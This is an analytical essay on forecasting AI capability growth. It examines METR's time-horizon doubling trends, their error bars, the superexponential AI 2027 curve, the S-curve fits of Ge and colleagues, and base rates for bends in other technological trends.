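That is a doubling time of about 110 days, almost the same as the original tasks gave for models from 2024 onwards and longer than the 89 days from the revised tasks. METR's headline doubling time halved between March 2025 and November 2026, but most of that change comes from a steepening already present in the data for 2024 and 2025, so the halving is poor evidence that progress sped up again during 2026.

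### What the error bars do to the date

METR calculates its error bars by bootstrapping. It repeats the whole analysis many times on random resamples of the tasks and attempts, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. For Claude Opus 4.5, the range runs from 170 to 729 minutes around an estimate of 320. The upper end is 2.3 times the estimate, down from 4.4 times on the original tasks. The data on long tasks is weak, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

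Lee reports an even wider range for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12. At 3.6 months per doubling, starting a forecast from 5 hours instead of 12 makes every target date four and a half months later, and starting from 66 hours makes every date nine months earlier.

A range that wide can also mislead anyone who joins two points by hand. Going from 12 hours in February 2026 to 27 hours in November looks like a doubling time of nearly eight months, a dramatic slowdown, but if the true February figure was 5 hours, the doubling time was 3.7 months. The two measurements also come from different sets of tasks, so a forecaster shouldn't infer a trend from them.

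The error bars on the slope matter more for distant targets. For models from 2023 onwards, METR's 95% range for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which puts the work-year 22 to 33 months away.

Some uncertainty comes from choices made in the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) warns that the results depend increasingly on these choices as fewer tasks remain that the models fail. One example was a mistake in regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted curves from taking extreme shapes. Correcting it lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less.

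The slope is more robust than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without treating the human times as exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. That would shift the 22-month forecast by about two months. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3, or about four months of progress at the recent pace. One possible bias remains untested for lack of data. If METR's stronger professionals tended to attempt the harder tasks, the long tasks would look too short, and the error would grow with task length.

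### Whether the line steepened in 2024

Most of the disagreement about dates is therefore about whether the break around 2024 is real. Epoch AI tested for it by fitting eight curves to the scores up to a certain date and measuring how badly each one missed the scores of the following six months. It then moved the date forward and repeated the test. A curve that fits past scores closely but predicts later ones badly does poorly on this test.

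On three measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves that keep steepening also predicted well on individual measures, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate. None of the eight candidates was an S-curve. The test was designed to check whether progress had sped up, and it had little power to detect a trend that was about to level off.

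The break looks similar in size whether progress is measured in ECI points or in hours of time horizon. In an earlier analysis, Epoch estimated that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so those rates imply doubling times of seven and a half months and four months. These are close to METR's own doubling times before and after the break. The two sets of estimates are not independent, though, because the rule of thumb comes from models that METR had tested.

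Epoch's fourth measure showed no break. It comes from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the results into time horizons and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, with a range of 3.8 to 5.8. The horizon was 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023, 1.9 hours for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The doubling time fell only slightly, from 5.3 months between the first two models to 4.6 months between the last two. Epoch cautions that it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real break.

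In *Straight lines on graphs*, Joel Becker, a METR researcher writing as joelbkr, doubts the common view that reinforcement learning made AI progress faster around 2024. He suspects that METR's tasks have come to resemble the ones that AI companies train on. Both testers and trainers want tasks that a computer can score cheaply, so METR's chart may show real progress on a shrinking share of work. The harder tasks may also favour AI systems, for example because a system can call the scoring program repeatedly while it works. Becker adds that, with about 20 data points, the apparent speed-up could be due to chance.

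Luck has become a weaker explanation since then, as Becker said it would if more data came in. The break appears on three measures, and METR still found a doubling time of 3.6 months on new tasks in late 2026. His point about training has held up better. The three measures with a break cover subjects that companies have trained for heavily, while Epoch notes that recent training has not focused on problems set up like WeirdML's. But WeirdML does not fit his account neatly, because its horizons were doubling about every five months before the supposed break, compared with every seven months for METR's.

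Becker informally separates general progress, which might double time horizons about every six months, from extra progress in whichever fields the companies choose to train for. This suggests using the steep line for software and other work that computers can check, and a shallower one elsewhere. At six months per doubling, a system with a time horizon of 27 hours would reach a work-year at the end of 2029. In most other fields, the system would also start from a shorter time horizon.

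There may have been another break in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. These scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Whether a chart shows this depends on which models it includes. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and an otherwise unchanged pace. He argues that this reading no longer works once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. A forecaster who includes such models has to date old and new ones the same way. Plotting old models by their public release and new ones by the earlier date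 on which training finished would steepen the line even if progress had not sped up.

### How straight-line forecasts have turned out

Few people come to trust these lines through argument. In Becker's experience, most who trust them began as sceptics, then noticed that the line's predictions of what AI would be able to do had been better than their own. He doubts that a blog post can convey this intuition, and offers his own more as an illustration than as evidence. Forecasts that give dates are a better test of whether the lines can be trusted.

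METR's original line was far too low, an error that critics of extrapolation did not expect. In March 2025, the leading model had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. Three doublings at seven months each would have brought that to 6.7 hours by late November 2026. The actual figure was 27 hours, two doublings higher, though it was measured on different tasks. A forecaster who had expected the trend to flatten would have missed by more.

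In his September 2025 essay *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, extended the trends of the time and predicted that models would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026. He also expected at least one model to match human experts across many industries by the end of 2026, and models to frequently outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027.

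When he wrote, the longest time horizon was GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short of eight hours. If the horizon doubled every seven months, it would reach eight hours in late August 2026. If it doubled every four months, it would get there in March. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours in February and corrected this to about 12 in March, so on METR's tasks the prediction came true several months early. METR notes that agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. In OpenAI's own research work, agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October 2026, which would fall short of the 50% standard.

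His prediction about experts is harder to score. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 had equalled or beaten professionals in about 71% of comparisons on GDPval, its test of well-specified tasks from 44 occupations. By that standard the prediction came true a year early. Someone who required a model to do those professionals' whole jobs would disagree. The prediction for the end of 2027 is still open.

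A METR researcher's forecast, described in the essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, shows how a single noisy measurement can make a good forecast look bad. At the start of 2026, the best model had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. The researcher allowed for the possibility that the recent pace was faster and forecast a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. Soon afterwards, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 made the forecast look much too low, but by November METR's figure was 27 hours, close to the original median.

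These successes are short-range. The two forecasts that did best looked about two doublings ahead, and the work-year is more than six doublings away. The line from March 2025 fell two doublings short within 21 months.

### The AI 2027 curve

Some forecasters extend a superexponential curve instead of a line. The AI Futures Project did so in the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, its scenario of April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In the superexponential version of that model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months, n doublings take

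T(n) = 10 · d · (1 − 0.9^n)

If each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, the total time for n doublings, T(n), stays below 10d however large n is, where d is the time the first doubling takes. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, roughly where the best models stood in early 2025, a horizon of one work-year is 13 doublings away. Those doublings take 58 months at a constant pace and 34 months on the superexponential curve, which passes every finite task length by month 45.

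The blogger titotal published a long critique of the model in June 2025. A central objection was that this curve hardly responds to how good AI is now. Suppose the best AI system could manage only tasks of 15 nanoseconds, putting it 36 doublings further from a work-year. Those extra doublings would add more than 13 years to the forecast at a constant pace, but only 11 months on the superexponential curve. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that doublings speed up by 10% each time, and titotal argued that neither the data nor the authors' reasoning gave much support for it.

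Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, replied that there were good reasons to expect such a curve. Moving from one-month to two-month tasks may demand fewer new skills than moving from one-day to two-day tasks. And if a sufficiently general AI would have an infinite time horizon, a trend that leads to such an AI has to curve upward at some point. The authors also accepted some of the technical criticisms and corrected the model. In December 2025 they replaced it with one that gave dates several years later, and in November 2026 they moved their dates forward again.

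Lifland's argument gives a reason for the line to curve eventually, but like the slogan that every exponential becomes a sigmoid, it gives little indication of when or how sharply. A forecaster has to look at the measurements to judge that.

Measured time horizons have so far lagged behind the original curve. In August 2025, METR put GPT-5's 80% time horizon at 25 minutes. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) called this strong evidence against the curve, which reached four hours by the end of that year. Another commenter noted that scores on a software benchmark were at 75%, while the scenario had them at 85% by the end of the month. The first commenter could not see how a model with eight times GPT-5's horizon would appear in 2025, and none did. But Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, on Naam's reading of METR's chart, so the curve was only a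 few months too early.

The gap then widened quickly. By late 2026, according to Naam, the scenario had AI completing tasks that take people months. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, METR's 27 hours at 50% corresponds to 5 to 7 hours at 80%, less than a twentieth of a working month.

The doubling times are another check. Under the 10% rule, the doubling time falls by a tenth of a month every month. If it had been four months at the start of 2025, it would have averaged 2.8 months since then and would now be 1.7. METR's latest estimate is 3.6 months. The public measurements fit a one-off steepening around 2024 better than a doubling time that keeps shrinking at that rate, though slower shrinkage would be hard to rule out.

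## Testing whether the trend has already bent

Anyone who extends the line assumes that it has not already begun to bend, but Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that it might have. How much the data can show depends on how much an S-curve differs from an exponential in its early years.

### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

When a logistic curve has reached a given percentage of its ceiling, it is that same percentage below the exponential it started on. At 10% of its ceiling it is 10% below the exponential, and at 50% it is 50% below. The table applies this to an S-curve with an early doubling time of seven months.

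| Months from the inflection point | Shortfall from the exponential | Equivalent delay (months) |
|---|---|---|
| −35 | 3% | 0.3 |
| −20 | 12% | 1.3 |
| −14 | 20% | 2.3 |
| −7 | 33% | 4.1 |
| 0 | 50% | 7 |
| +7 | 67% | 11.1 |
| +14 | 80% | 16.3 |

Twenty months before the inflection point, the S-curve is only 12% below the exponential trend, as if every new model had come out about six weeks late. The error bars on a single model are far wider than that. When METR (2026) tested its own modelling assumptions, it estimated that the choice of tasks alone often creates uncertainty of a factor of two in each direction. The S-curve does not fall that far behind the exponential until the inflection point.

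Combining many models reduces the uncertainty only partly, because the estimates are least certain for the newest models, which are the ones that would reveal a bend. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Leaving them out changed most models' time horizons by 5–10%, but it cut Claude Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to 7.2. That 40% drop is as large as the shortfall the S-curve in the table would show four months before its inflection point.

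METR also found that better performance can lower a model's estimated time horizon. When it altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. The fitted curve gives a strong model almost no chance of failing an easy task, so a few such failures make the whole curve shallower and move the 50% point towards longer tasks. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper and moves the 50% point back. Someone looking only at the time horizons could have mistaken the improvement for the start of a slowdown.

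The ceiling is even harder to estimate than the shortfall. Three equally spaced readings determine a logistic curve exactly, so a small example can show how an error changes the estimated ceiling. Suppose three readings, taken seven months apart, are one hour, two hours, and close to four hours.

| Third reading (hours) | Ceiling of the S-curve through all three (hours) |
|---|---|
| 4.0 | none (pure exponential) |
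| 3.9 | 40 |
| 3.8 | 20 |
| 3.6 | 10 |
| 3.2 | 5 |

Lowering one reading by 5%, from 3.8 hours to 3.6, halves the ceiling. If that reading were slightly above four hours, no S-curve would fit. Real analyses use more than three points, but the latest points still largely determine the ceiling, and METR's can be wrong by a factor of two.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis of METR's results, reached the same conclusion with far more data. It fitted four curves to the outcomes of METR's tasks, for models up to GPT-5.2. One was an exponential trend, two could accelerate, and one had a ceiling. All four fitted about equally well, with or without METR's older data, but their forecasts differed widely. The exponential reached a time horizon of one month in September 2028, on average, and one of the accelerating curves reached it in November 2027.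 The curve with a ceiling almost never reached it. A further curve in the analysis rises to infinity on a specific date. The estimate of that date barely changed from the initial assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

### What it means to say that the inflection point has passed

A logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling, so it can at most double afterwards. Someone who fits such a curve to time horizons and puts the inflection point in the past is therefore predicting that the time horizon will never double again from its level on that date. This is a much stronger claim than saying that progress will slow down. In METR's data, a doubling has recently taken about four months. If the doubling time rose to eight months and stayed there, the trend would have bent sharply, but the time horizon would still grow without limit.

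The meaning of "the inflection point has passed" also depends on the scale. Suppose that an S-curve in the logarithm of the time horizon starts from GPT-2's 2 seconds and reaches its inflection point at two hours. It has then gone through about 12 doublings and has another 12 to come, which would take it to 7,200 hours, or more than three working years. An S-curve in plain hours with the same inflection point would level off at four hours. A forecaster who hears the claim should therefore ask what the ceiling is.

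### The two S-curves of Ge, Bastani and Bastani

Ge and colleagues used METR's estimates for 15 models that had led the field, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Their simpler analysis fitted one logistic curve to the time horizons, with an inflection point on June 6, 2025. They did not stress the curve's ceiling, but it can be estimated because a logistic curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection point. That date falls between the releases of o3 and GPT-5. On METR's original tasks, GPT-5 had a time horizon of 137 minutes and o3 a somewhat shorter one, so the curve should be at roughly two hours on that date and level off at roughly four.

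According to Ge and colleagues, Kwa and colleagues also considered a logistic curve and reported an inflection point far in the future. The later analysis used the same type of curve but put the inflection point in the recent past. Its data were newer and its methods may have differed, but one would expect this instability when the ceiling is so hard to estimate.

The second analysis splits ability into two parts that multiply each other:

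time horizon = γ1 · b · (1 + γ2 · r)

Here b is the ability of the base model, which comes from its size and training data, and r is the quality of its step-by-step reasoning. The constants γ1 and γ2 set the weight of each part. For a model without reasoning, r is zero and the bracket equals one. If reasoning raises the bracket to five, for example, a time horizon that would have been 20 minutes becomes 100 minutes. Ge and colleagues chose multiplication because reasoning is useless without a strong base model and greatly increases what a strong one can do.

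They let b and r each follow a logistic curve over time. The fit put the inflection point for base ability on November 21, 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. The inflection point for reasoning fell on June 6, 2026, then four months away. They attributed the levelling-off of base models to the cost of making them bigger.

### How a product of S-curves can look exponential

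Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about this kind of model. It covers the product of several logistic curves that start with the same growth rate but have evenly spaced inflection points. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Early on, every curve grows exponentially, so the product also grows exponentially, and faster than any one of them. Soon after each curve passes its inflection point, it stops contributing to growth, and the product's growth rate falls by that curve's share. After the last inflection point, the product is at least a quarter of its ceiling.

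With four curves and a doubling time of three months at the start, the stages look roughly like this.

| Curves still growing | Doubling time of the product (months) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 12 |
| 0 | growth ends |

On a logarithmic chart the product of the curves flattens gradually, and with noisy data a long stretch of it could look straight. The more curves there are, the harder the flattening is to detect. With 20 curves, the doubling time would lengthen by only 5% when the first one flattened. The theorem therefore gives a good reason to doubt a straight line, because a trend can keep rising while the things that sustain it run out one after another.

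But growth in a product of this kind can only slow, because all its curves are growing from the beginning. METR's trend sped up, with its doubling time falling from about seven months to about four. The two-part model can match a speed-up because reasoning enters partway through, with o1-preview. Once new parts can enter, though, the theorem no longer implies that growth must slow. As long as new parts arrive as fast as the old ones flatten, the product can grow exponentially. Ge and colleagues recognise this. They interpret METR's forecast as a bet on further breakthroughs, and leave experts in the field to judge whether another one as large as reasoning is likely.

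### What the error table compares

To support the S-curves, Ge and colleagues calculated how far each curve was from the 15 time horizons. The table gives each curve's mean squared error, the square root of that error as a typical miss in minutes, and the number of adjustable parameters.

| Curve | Adjustable numbers | Mean squared error | Typical miss (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 3 | 27 | 5 |
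| Two parts, both S-curves | 6 | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 2 | 340 | 18 |
| Two parts, both flexible splines | 14 | 512 | 23 |
| Two parts, both exponential | 6 | 2,875 | 54 |

The single S-curve seems to fit best by a wide margin, but the errors are measured in minutes rather than logarithms, so the newest models dominate the comparison. Suppose a curve gives GPT-2 a time horizon of 200 seconds instead of 2. That estimate is a hundred times too high, but the miss is only 3.3 minutes, which adds 11 to the total of squared errors. A 10% miss on GPT-5 is 13.7 minutes and adds 188. Measured in doublings, the GPT-2 miss is much larger, at 6.6 compared with 0.14 for GPT-5.

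A few models from late 2024 and 2025 therefore determined most of the fit. Ge and colleagues describe progress from o1-preview in September 2024 to the end of their data in November 2025 as the nearly straight middle section of an S-curve. A logistic curve is straightest at its inflection point, so fitting one to a fairly straight series of points tends to put the inflection point near the middle of the series. The middle of this period was in April 2025, seven weeks before the inflection point they found. Their June 2025 date probably reflects where the data started and stopped at least as much as any change in AI progress at that time.

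The curves were also fitted to different objectives. METR's exponential minimises errors in the logarithm of the time horizon, the single S-curve minimises errors in minutes, and the two-part models maximise the likelihood of the task results. Only the single S-curve was fitted to the measure in the table. The last row shows how much this matters. With its reasoning term set close to zero, the model with two exponential parts becomes a plain exponential, so it could have matched METR's error of 340, but its error was more than eight times as large. Similarly, the two-part S-curve model could have reproduced the single S-curve and its error of 27.

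Finally, Ge and colleagues measured all the errors in-sample, scoring each curve on the same points they had used to fit it. This favors curves with more adjustable parameters, even if they forecast badly. They acknowledge this and the mismatch of goals, and say that the comparison with METR's curve is not rigorous.

They said they wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and that they were not offering a rigorous forecast of their own. A later version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a blunter title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract repeats the disclaimer and also calls for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

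### Which curve the next models contradicted

The first evidence against the single S-curve was already public when the paper came out. Claude Opus 4.5 was released on November 24, 2025, five days after the last model in the analysis, and METR added it to its chart on December 19. Its time horizon on the original tasks was about 4.8 hours, above the four-hour ceiling that the curve implies. The error bars included lower values, so this result alone would not have shown that the curve was wrong.

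Claude Opus 4.6 was stronger evidence against the paper. Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the day the paper appeared, "effectively debunking the paper in real time". The debunking came slightly later, as the paper is dated February 9 and METR published its estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on February 20. Astral Codex Ten gave the paper first place in its "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame".

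This criticism is fair when applied to the single S-curve. By then METR had moved to its revised tasks, on which o3 and GPT-5 have time horizons of 121 and 214 minutes. An inflection point between them would put the ceiling at about five and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon is 12 hours, more than twice that ceiling, and it is still above it at 7.2 hours when public tasks are excluded. The bottom of the error range, 5 hours, is just below the ceiling, so someone could have kept defending the curve for a few more months. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues had estimated one model's time horizon at 27 hours.

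The two-part model's projection, by contrast, stayed close to METR's seven-month line until about July 3, 2026. That line gives a time horizon of roughly 3 to 5 hours for February 2026, depending on whether it starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or o3. Claude Opus 4.6 was far above both projections, so its release showed that both were too low but could not show which had the right shape.

They were due to separate in the summer, but the measurements changed just before then. As Nguyen and Fithian note, METR's original chart ended in May 2026 with Claude Mythos, which scored about 16 hours, the longest time horizon the old tasks could reliably measure. The November figure comes from new tasks, so no continuous series runs through July.

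The two-part model can still be checked roughly. By July, both it and METR's old line had reached about 4 to 8 hours. The model's reasoning part could at most double after its inflection point in June 2026. The base part could at most double from its November 2024 level, and it should have made most of that gain by June. The whole model could therefore grow a little more than twofold after June, to roughly 10 to 20 hours. The absolute limit is fourfold growth, or about 32 hours from the higher starting point, and that requires base ability not to have improved since 2024. A time horizon of 27 hours, on a trend that doubles every 3.6 months, is very hard to reconcile with these limits. The two-part model has failed too, though less clearly than the single S-curve.

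OpenAI's internal data point the same way. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled between March and October 2026. That is not a plateau, but two data points cannot show whether or when growth slowed between them. The best evidence for a bend comes from Naam, who finds that the 80% time horizon on OpenAI's work grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict. The 80% figure is fragile, however, and the slower growth is a bend only if the same measure grew faster before June. It may instead have followed a shallower line all along.

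Ge and colleagues were right that the forecasts were fragile, but the error was in the opposite direction from the one they had warned about. METR's seven-month trend line missed the November 2026 level by two doublings, or a factor of four.

A defender of the two-part model could say that a third part arrived. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, attributes much of the recent advance to tools around the language model, such as programs that run and check its code. These tools could be another S-curve that multiplies the first two. This explanation may be correct, but someone can add another S-curve every time progress passes a predicted ceiling, and a model that allows this is compatible with any trend, past or future.

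### A fair test for a bend

The failures above suggest measuring errors on a logarithmic scale, so that a miss by a factor of two counts the same for GPT-4 as for a model released last month. This suits the way the time horizon grows and keeps a few recent models from dominating the result.

The test should also score the curves on data they were not fitted to. Epoch AI's test for acceleration is a good template. It scored each curve on the six months after the curve's data ended. Epoch chose the six-month window in advance and checked whether dropping a single observation would change which curve scored best. An unnecessary parameter does not help a curve predict new data, since it mostly makes the curve follow noise. Adapting Epoch's test to look for a bend would require adding an S-curve and a line whose slope can fall.

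Even a good held-out test has little power while the curves are close together. Critics can give it much more power by specifying a ceiling before the data arrive. The table starts from 27 hours in November 2026 and compares an exponential with two S-curves, all with an early doubling time of 3.6 months.

| | November 2026 | May 2027 | November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 27 hours | 86 hours | 272 hours |
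| S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours | 27 hours | 81 hours | 219 hours |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 100 hours | 27 hours | 54 hours | 79 hours |

If METR's readings can be wrong by a factor of two, no reading in May 2027 could separate the three curves with confidence. By November 2027, a reading above 200 hours would rule out the 100-hour ceiling, because the true value would have to be above 100. A reading below 136 hours would count against the exponential in the same way, and anything in between would leave the question open. The 1,000-hour ceiling would still be almost indistinguishable from no ceiling, so a critic who expects that ceiling would have to wait longer for a test, but would mostly agree with the forecast for 2027.

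A critic can predict a bend without predicting a ceiling. *METR Time Horizons* does this by tying a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 to heavier spending on reinforcement learning. This prediction is better than most because it gives a cause and a rough date. If growth slows to its old pace of about threefold a year, then a year after the bend the time horizon should be about a third of what the tenfold-a-year trend would give. That gap is more than a factor of two, so the data could show it.

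Both tests need the same kind of tasks before and after the supposed bend, or enough old models retested on the new tasks to connect the two series. When a set of tasks becomes too easy to measure models' 50% time horizons, it can still be used to measure their 80% time horizons. Marcus notes that Claude Mythos had nearly exhausted METR's tasks only by the 50% standard, and that a stricter standard leaves plenty of room. However, METR found that reasonable alternative fits could double the 80% figure for recent models. If the tester uses the same fit throughout, much of that error should affect every model similarly and not change the slope. For the 50% time horizon, a test in late 2027 would need tasks that take people several hundred hours, and enough of them to distinguish a horizon of 79 hours from one of 272.

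## Setting a base rate for bends

The measurements up to November 2026 could not reveal a bend that was just beginning. To estimate how likely one is, a forecaster can look at how often other technological trends have bent. The share that bent is the base rate, and the set of trends is the reference class. An ideal study would follow several hundred trends from their beginnings and count how many bent in each year. No published study seems to have done this. The closest ones measure how far forecasts missed, so a forecaster has to work out the odds of a bend indirectly.

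### What counts as a bend

Anyone counting bends must decide how long a fall in a trend's growth rate has to last to count as one. Gas-discharge lamps, the family that includes fluorescent tubes, hardly improved for almost 20 years and lost their lead to arc-discharge lamps. Then, as Sood describes, a large improvement put them ahead again. Someone who counts any five-year stall would record a bend early in that period, but someone who requires 25 years would record none.

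Long stalls are common. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) tracked the best product on sale for each of 25 technologies, then estimated how large each technology's next improvement would be and how long it would take.

| Technology | Expected improvement | Expected wait (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Incandescent bulbs | 12% | 19.7 |
| Gas-discharge lamps | 31% | 14.0 |
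| LED lamps | 40% | 3.6 |
| LCD screens | 65% | 3.3 |
| Magnetic storage | 42% | 1.3 |

If two flat years counted as a bend, the trend for LCD screens would have one between almost any two improvements, but if a bend required ten flat years, there might be none.

The base rate also depends on the time span. Suppose every trend has a 10% chance of bending in any given year. Then 19% of trends bend within two years, 65% within ten and 88% within twenty. So a critic who points out that nearly all trends eventually bend and a forecaster who expects this one to last two more years could both be right.

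### Trends in cost

The largest studies track costs. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) uses 10 to 39 years of data on each of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. It tests formulas by hindcasting, or forecasting from a past date and checking the result, as Epoch AI did for AI progress. In the most accurate formula, costs fall as total production accumulates, but a straight line on a logarithmic scale did almost as well. Computer hardware improved faster than the other technologies, but along the same kind of curve.

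Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, made more than 6,000 such forecasts for 53 technologies, reaching up to 20 years ahead. Most of their tests used only six years of past data. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though there are few data at that range. Several trends clearly broke, but the breaks were too small and rare to make the forecasts useless. Slowdowns and speed-ups seem to have roughly cancelled out over the first decade.

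Their method also gives a rule for how errors grow. If a forecaster has m years of past changes and looks τ years ahead, the squared error grows in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from new shocks, which pile up year after year. The second comes from having measured the slope wrongly, and it catches up with the first when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data go back. With seven years of data, the sum is 2.6 for a forecast two years ahead and 14 for one seven years ahead. The typical error, which is proportional to the square root, is therefore 2.3 times as large at seven years as at two. (Actual errors were larger than this simple version of the rule predicts, because good and bad years tended to cluster.)

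Fast-improving technologies were also more erratic. For the fastest ones, a typical year's deviation from the trend was about three-quarters of a year's progress. If AI followed the same pattern, the forecast of a work-year time horizon in October 2028 would be uncertain by more than a year in either direction. This range allows for breaks of the usual size and frequency. The estimate is rough because AI time horizons have grown far faster than anything in the sample, but it helps correct the narrower error bars that come from fitting a line to METR's data alone.

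Both studies selected for trends that lasted. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of data, which excludes anything that failed early. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record. One of these was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known that nuclear power would fail this test. A technology that improved for ten years and then reversed could have failed it too. Of the 53 technologies that remained, 39 are chemicals and metals, which are an odd comparison for AI.

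### Trends in performance

A time horizon measures what a system can do, so a trend in time horizons is a trend in performance. Trends in performance can differ from trends in cost, because a factory can make the same product more cheaply for decades without improving it.

The research on performance seems to conflict. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites many studies in which individual technologies improved exponentially over the long term. According to *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018), Magee and colleagues found that improvement rates ranged from 3.1% to 65% a year across technologies, and that each technology's rate was roughly constant over time.

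Sood and colleagues got a much less encouraging result. They withheld the last five years of data for each technology and tested how well several methods predicted them. One method assumed that performance would not change. Another, their own "step and wait" model, assumed that performance would stay flat between sudden jumps.

| Method | Median error (logarithmic units) | Approximate size of the miss |
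|---|---|---|
| Step and wait | 0.20 | 22% |
| No change | 0.24 | 27% |
| S-curve (logistic) | 0.27 | 31% |
| Exponential | 0.45 | 57% |

Predicting no progress beat both the exponential and the S-curve. This counts against extending a line by habit, but it doesn't support the S-curve either. When Sood and colleagues added facts to the models, such as the number of competing technologies, the exponential improved to 0.30 and the logistic curve worsened to 0.31. Sood also reports that most technologies improve in spurts after long periods without progress, rather than following S-curves.

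The test has weaknesses. It covered the same five years, 2005 to 2009, for every technology, so anything unusual about that period affected every result. The sample also includes incandescent bulbs, which had been on sale since 1879 and which few people in 2005 would have expected to improve much.

The two sets of findings are compatible if they describe different lengths of time. A screen technology that improves by 65% every three or four years is flat in most years but looks exponential over thirty. Frontier AI models come out every few weeks, so the time-horizon chart resembles the smoother trends in having had no flat stretch of several years. But METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months, while Magee's fastest technology, which improved by 65% a year, took about 17 months to double. These samples don't show how long such a steep trend usually lasts.

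### Trends that stopped and trends that didn't

Individual cases cannot supply a base rate, but they show how trends end and how forecasters go wrong.

| Trend | Start | Later level | Doublings | Years | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air speed record | 41 km/h (1906) | 3,530 km/h (1976) | 6.4 | 70 | No increase |
| Processor clock speed | 5 MHz (1978) | 3.8 GHz (2004) | 9.6 | 26 | Less than one doubling |
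| Transistors per chip | 29,000 (1978) | 16 billion (2020) | 19 | 42 | Still rising |
| Solar module price per watt | $1,910 (1956) | $0.82 (2013) | 11 (halvings) | 57 | About $0.10 by 2024 |
| AI time horizon | 2 seconds (2019) | 27 hours (2026) | 15.6 | Nearly 8 | Unknown |

The official air speed record has stood since an American SR-71 spy plane set it in July 1976. Astral Codex Ten attributes the end of the trend to engines nearing their maximum speed and to no government wanting to pay for something faster. The record also depends on how it is defined, since the X-15 rocket plane flew twice as fast in 1967 but did not qualify because it was launched from another aircraft in mid-air.

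From Intel's 8086 in 1978 to its fastest Pentium 4 in 2004, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every 2.2 years, and clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, doubled every 2.7 years. Intel had expected the Pentium 4's design to reach 10 GHz, but smaller transistors had stopped running proportionally cooler, and chips that fast would have overheated. Apple's M1, from 2020, has 128 times as many transistors as that Pentium 4 but a slower clock, at 3.2 GHz. Manufacturers used the additional transistors for more processor cores and specialised circuits. A forecaster who extended both trends in 2004 would have been right about transistor counts but badly wrong about clock speed.

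Solar power is the standard example of a bend that forecasters repeatedly and wrongly predicted. Year after year, the main scenarios in the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* showed annual installations levelling off, as a chart by Auke Hoekstra documents. But annual installations rose from about 17 gigawatts in 2010 to about 600 in 2024, doubling every 2.7 years. In the agency's defence, the scenarios showed what would happen under given policies, and governments kept changing those policies.

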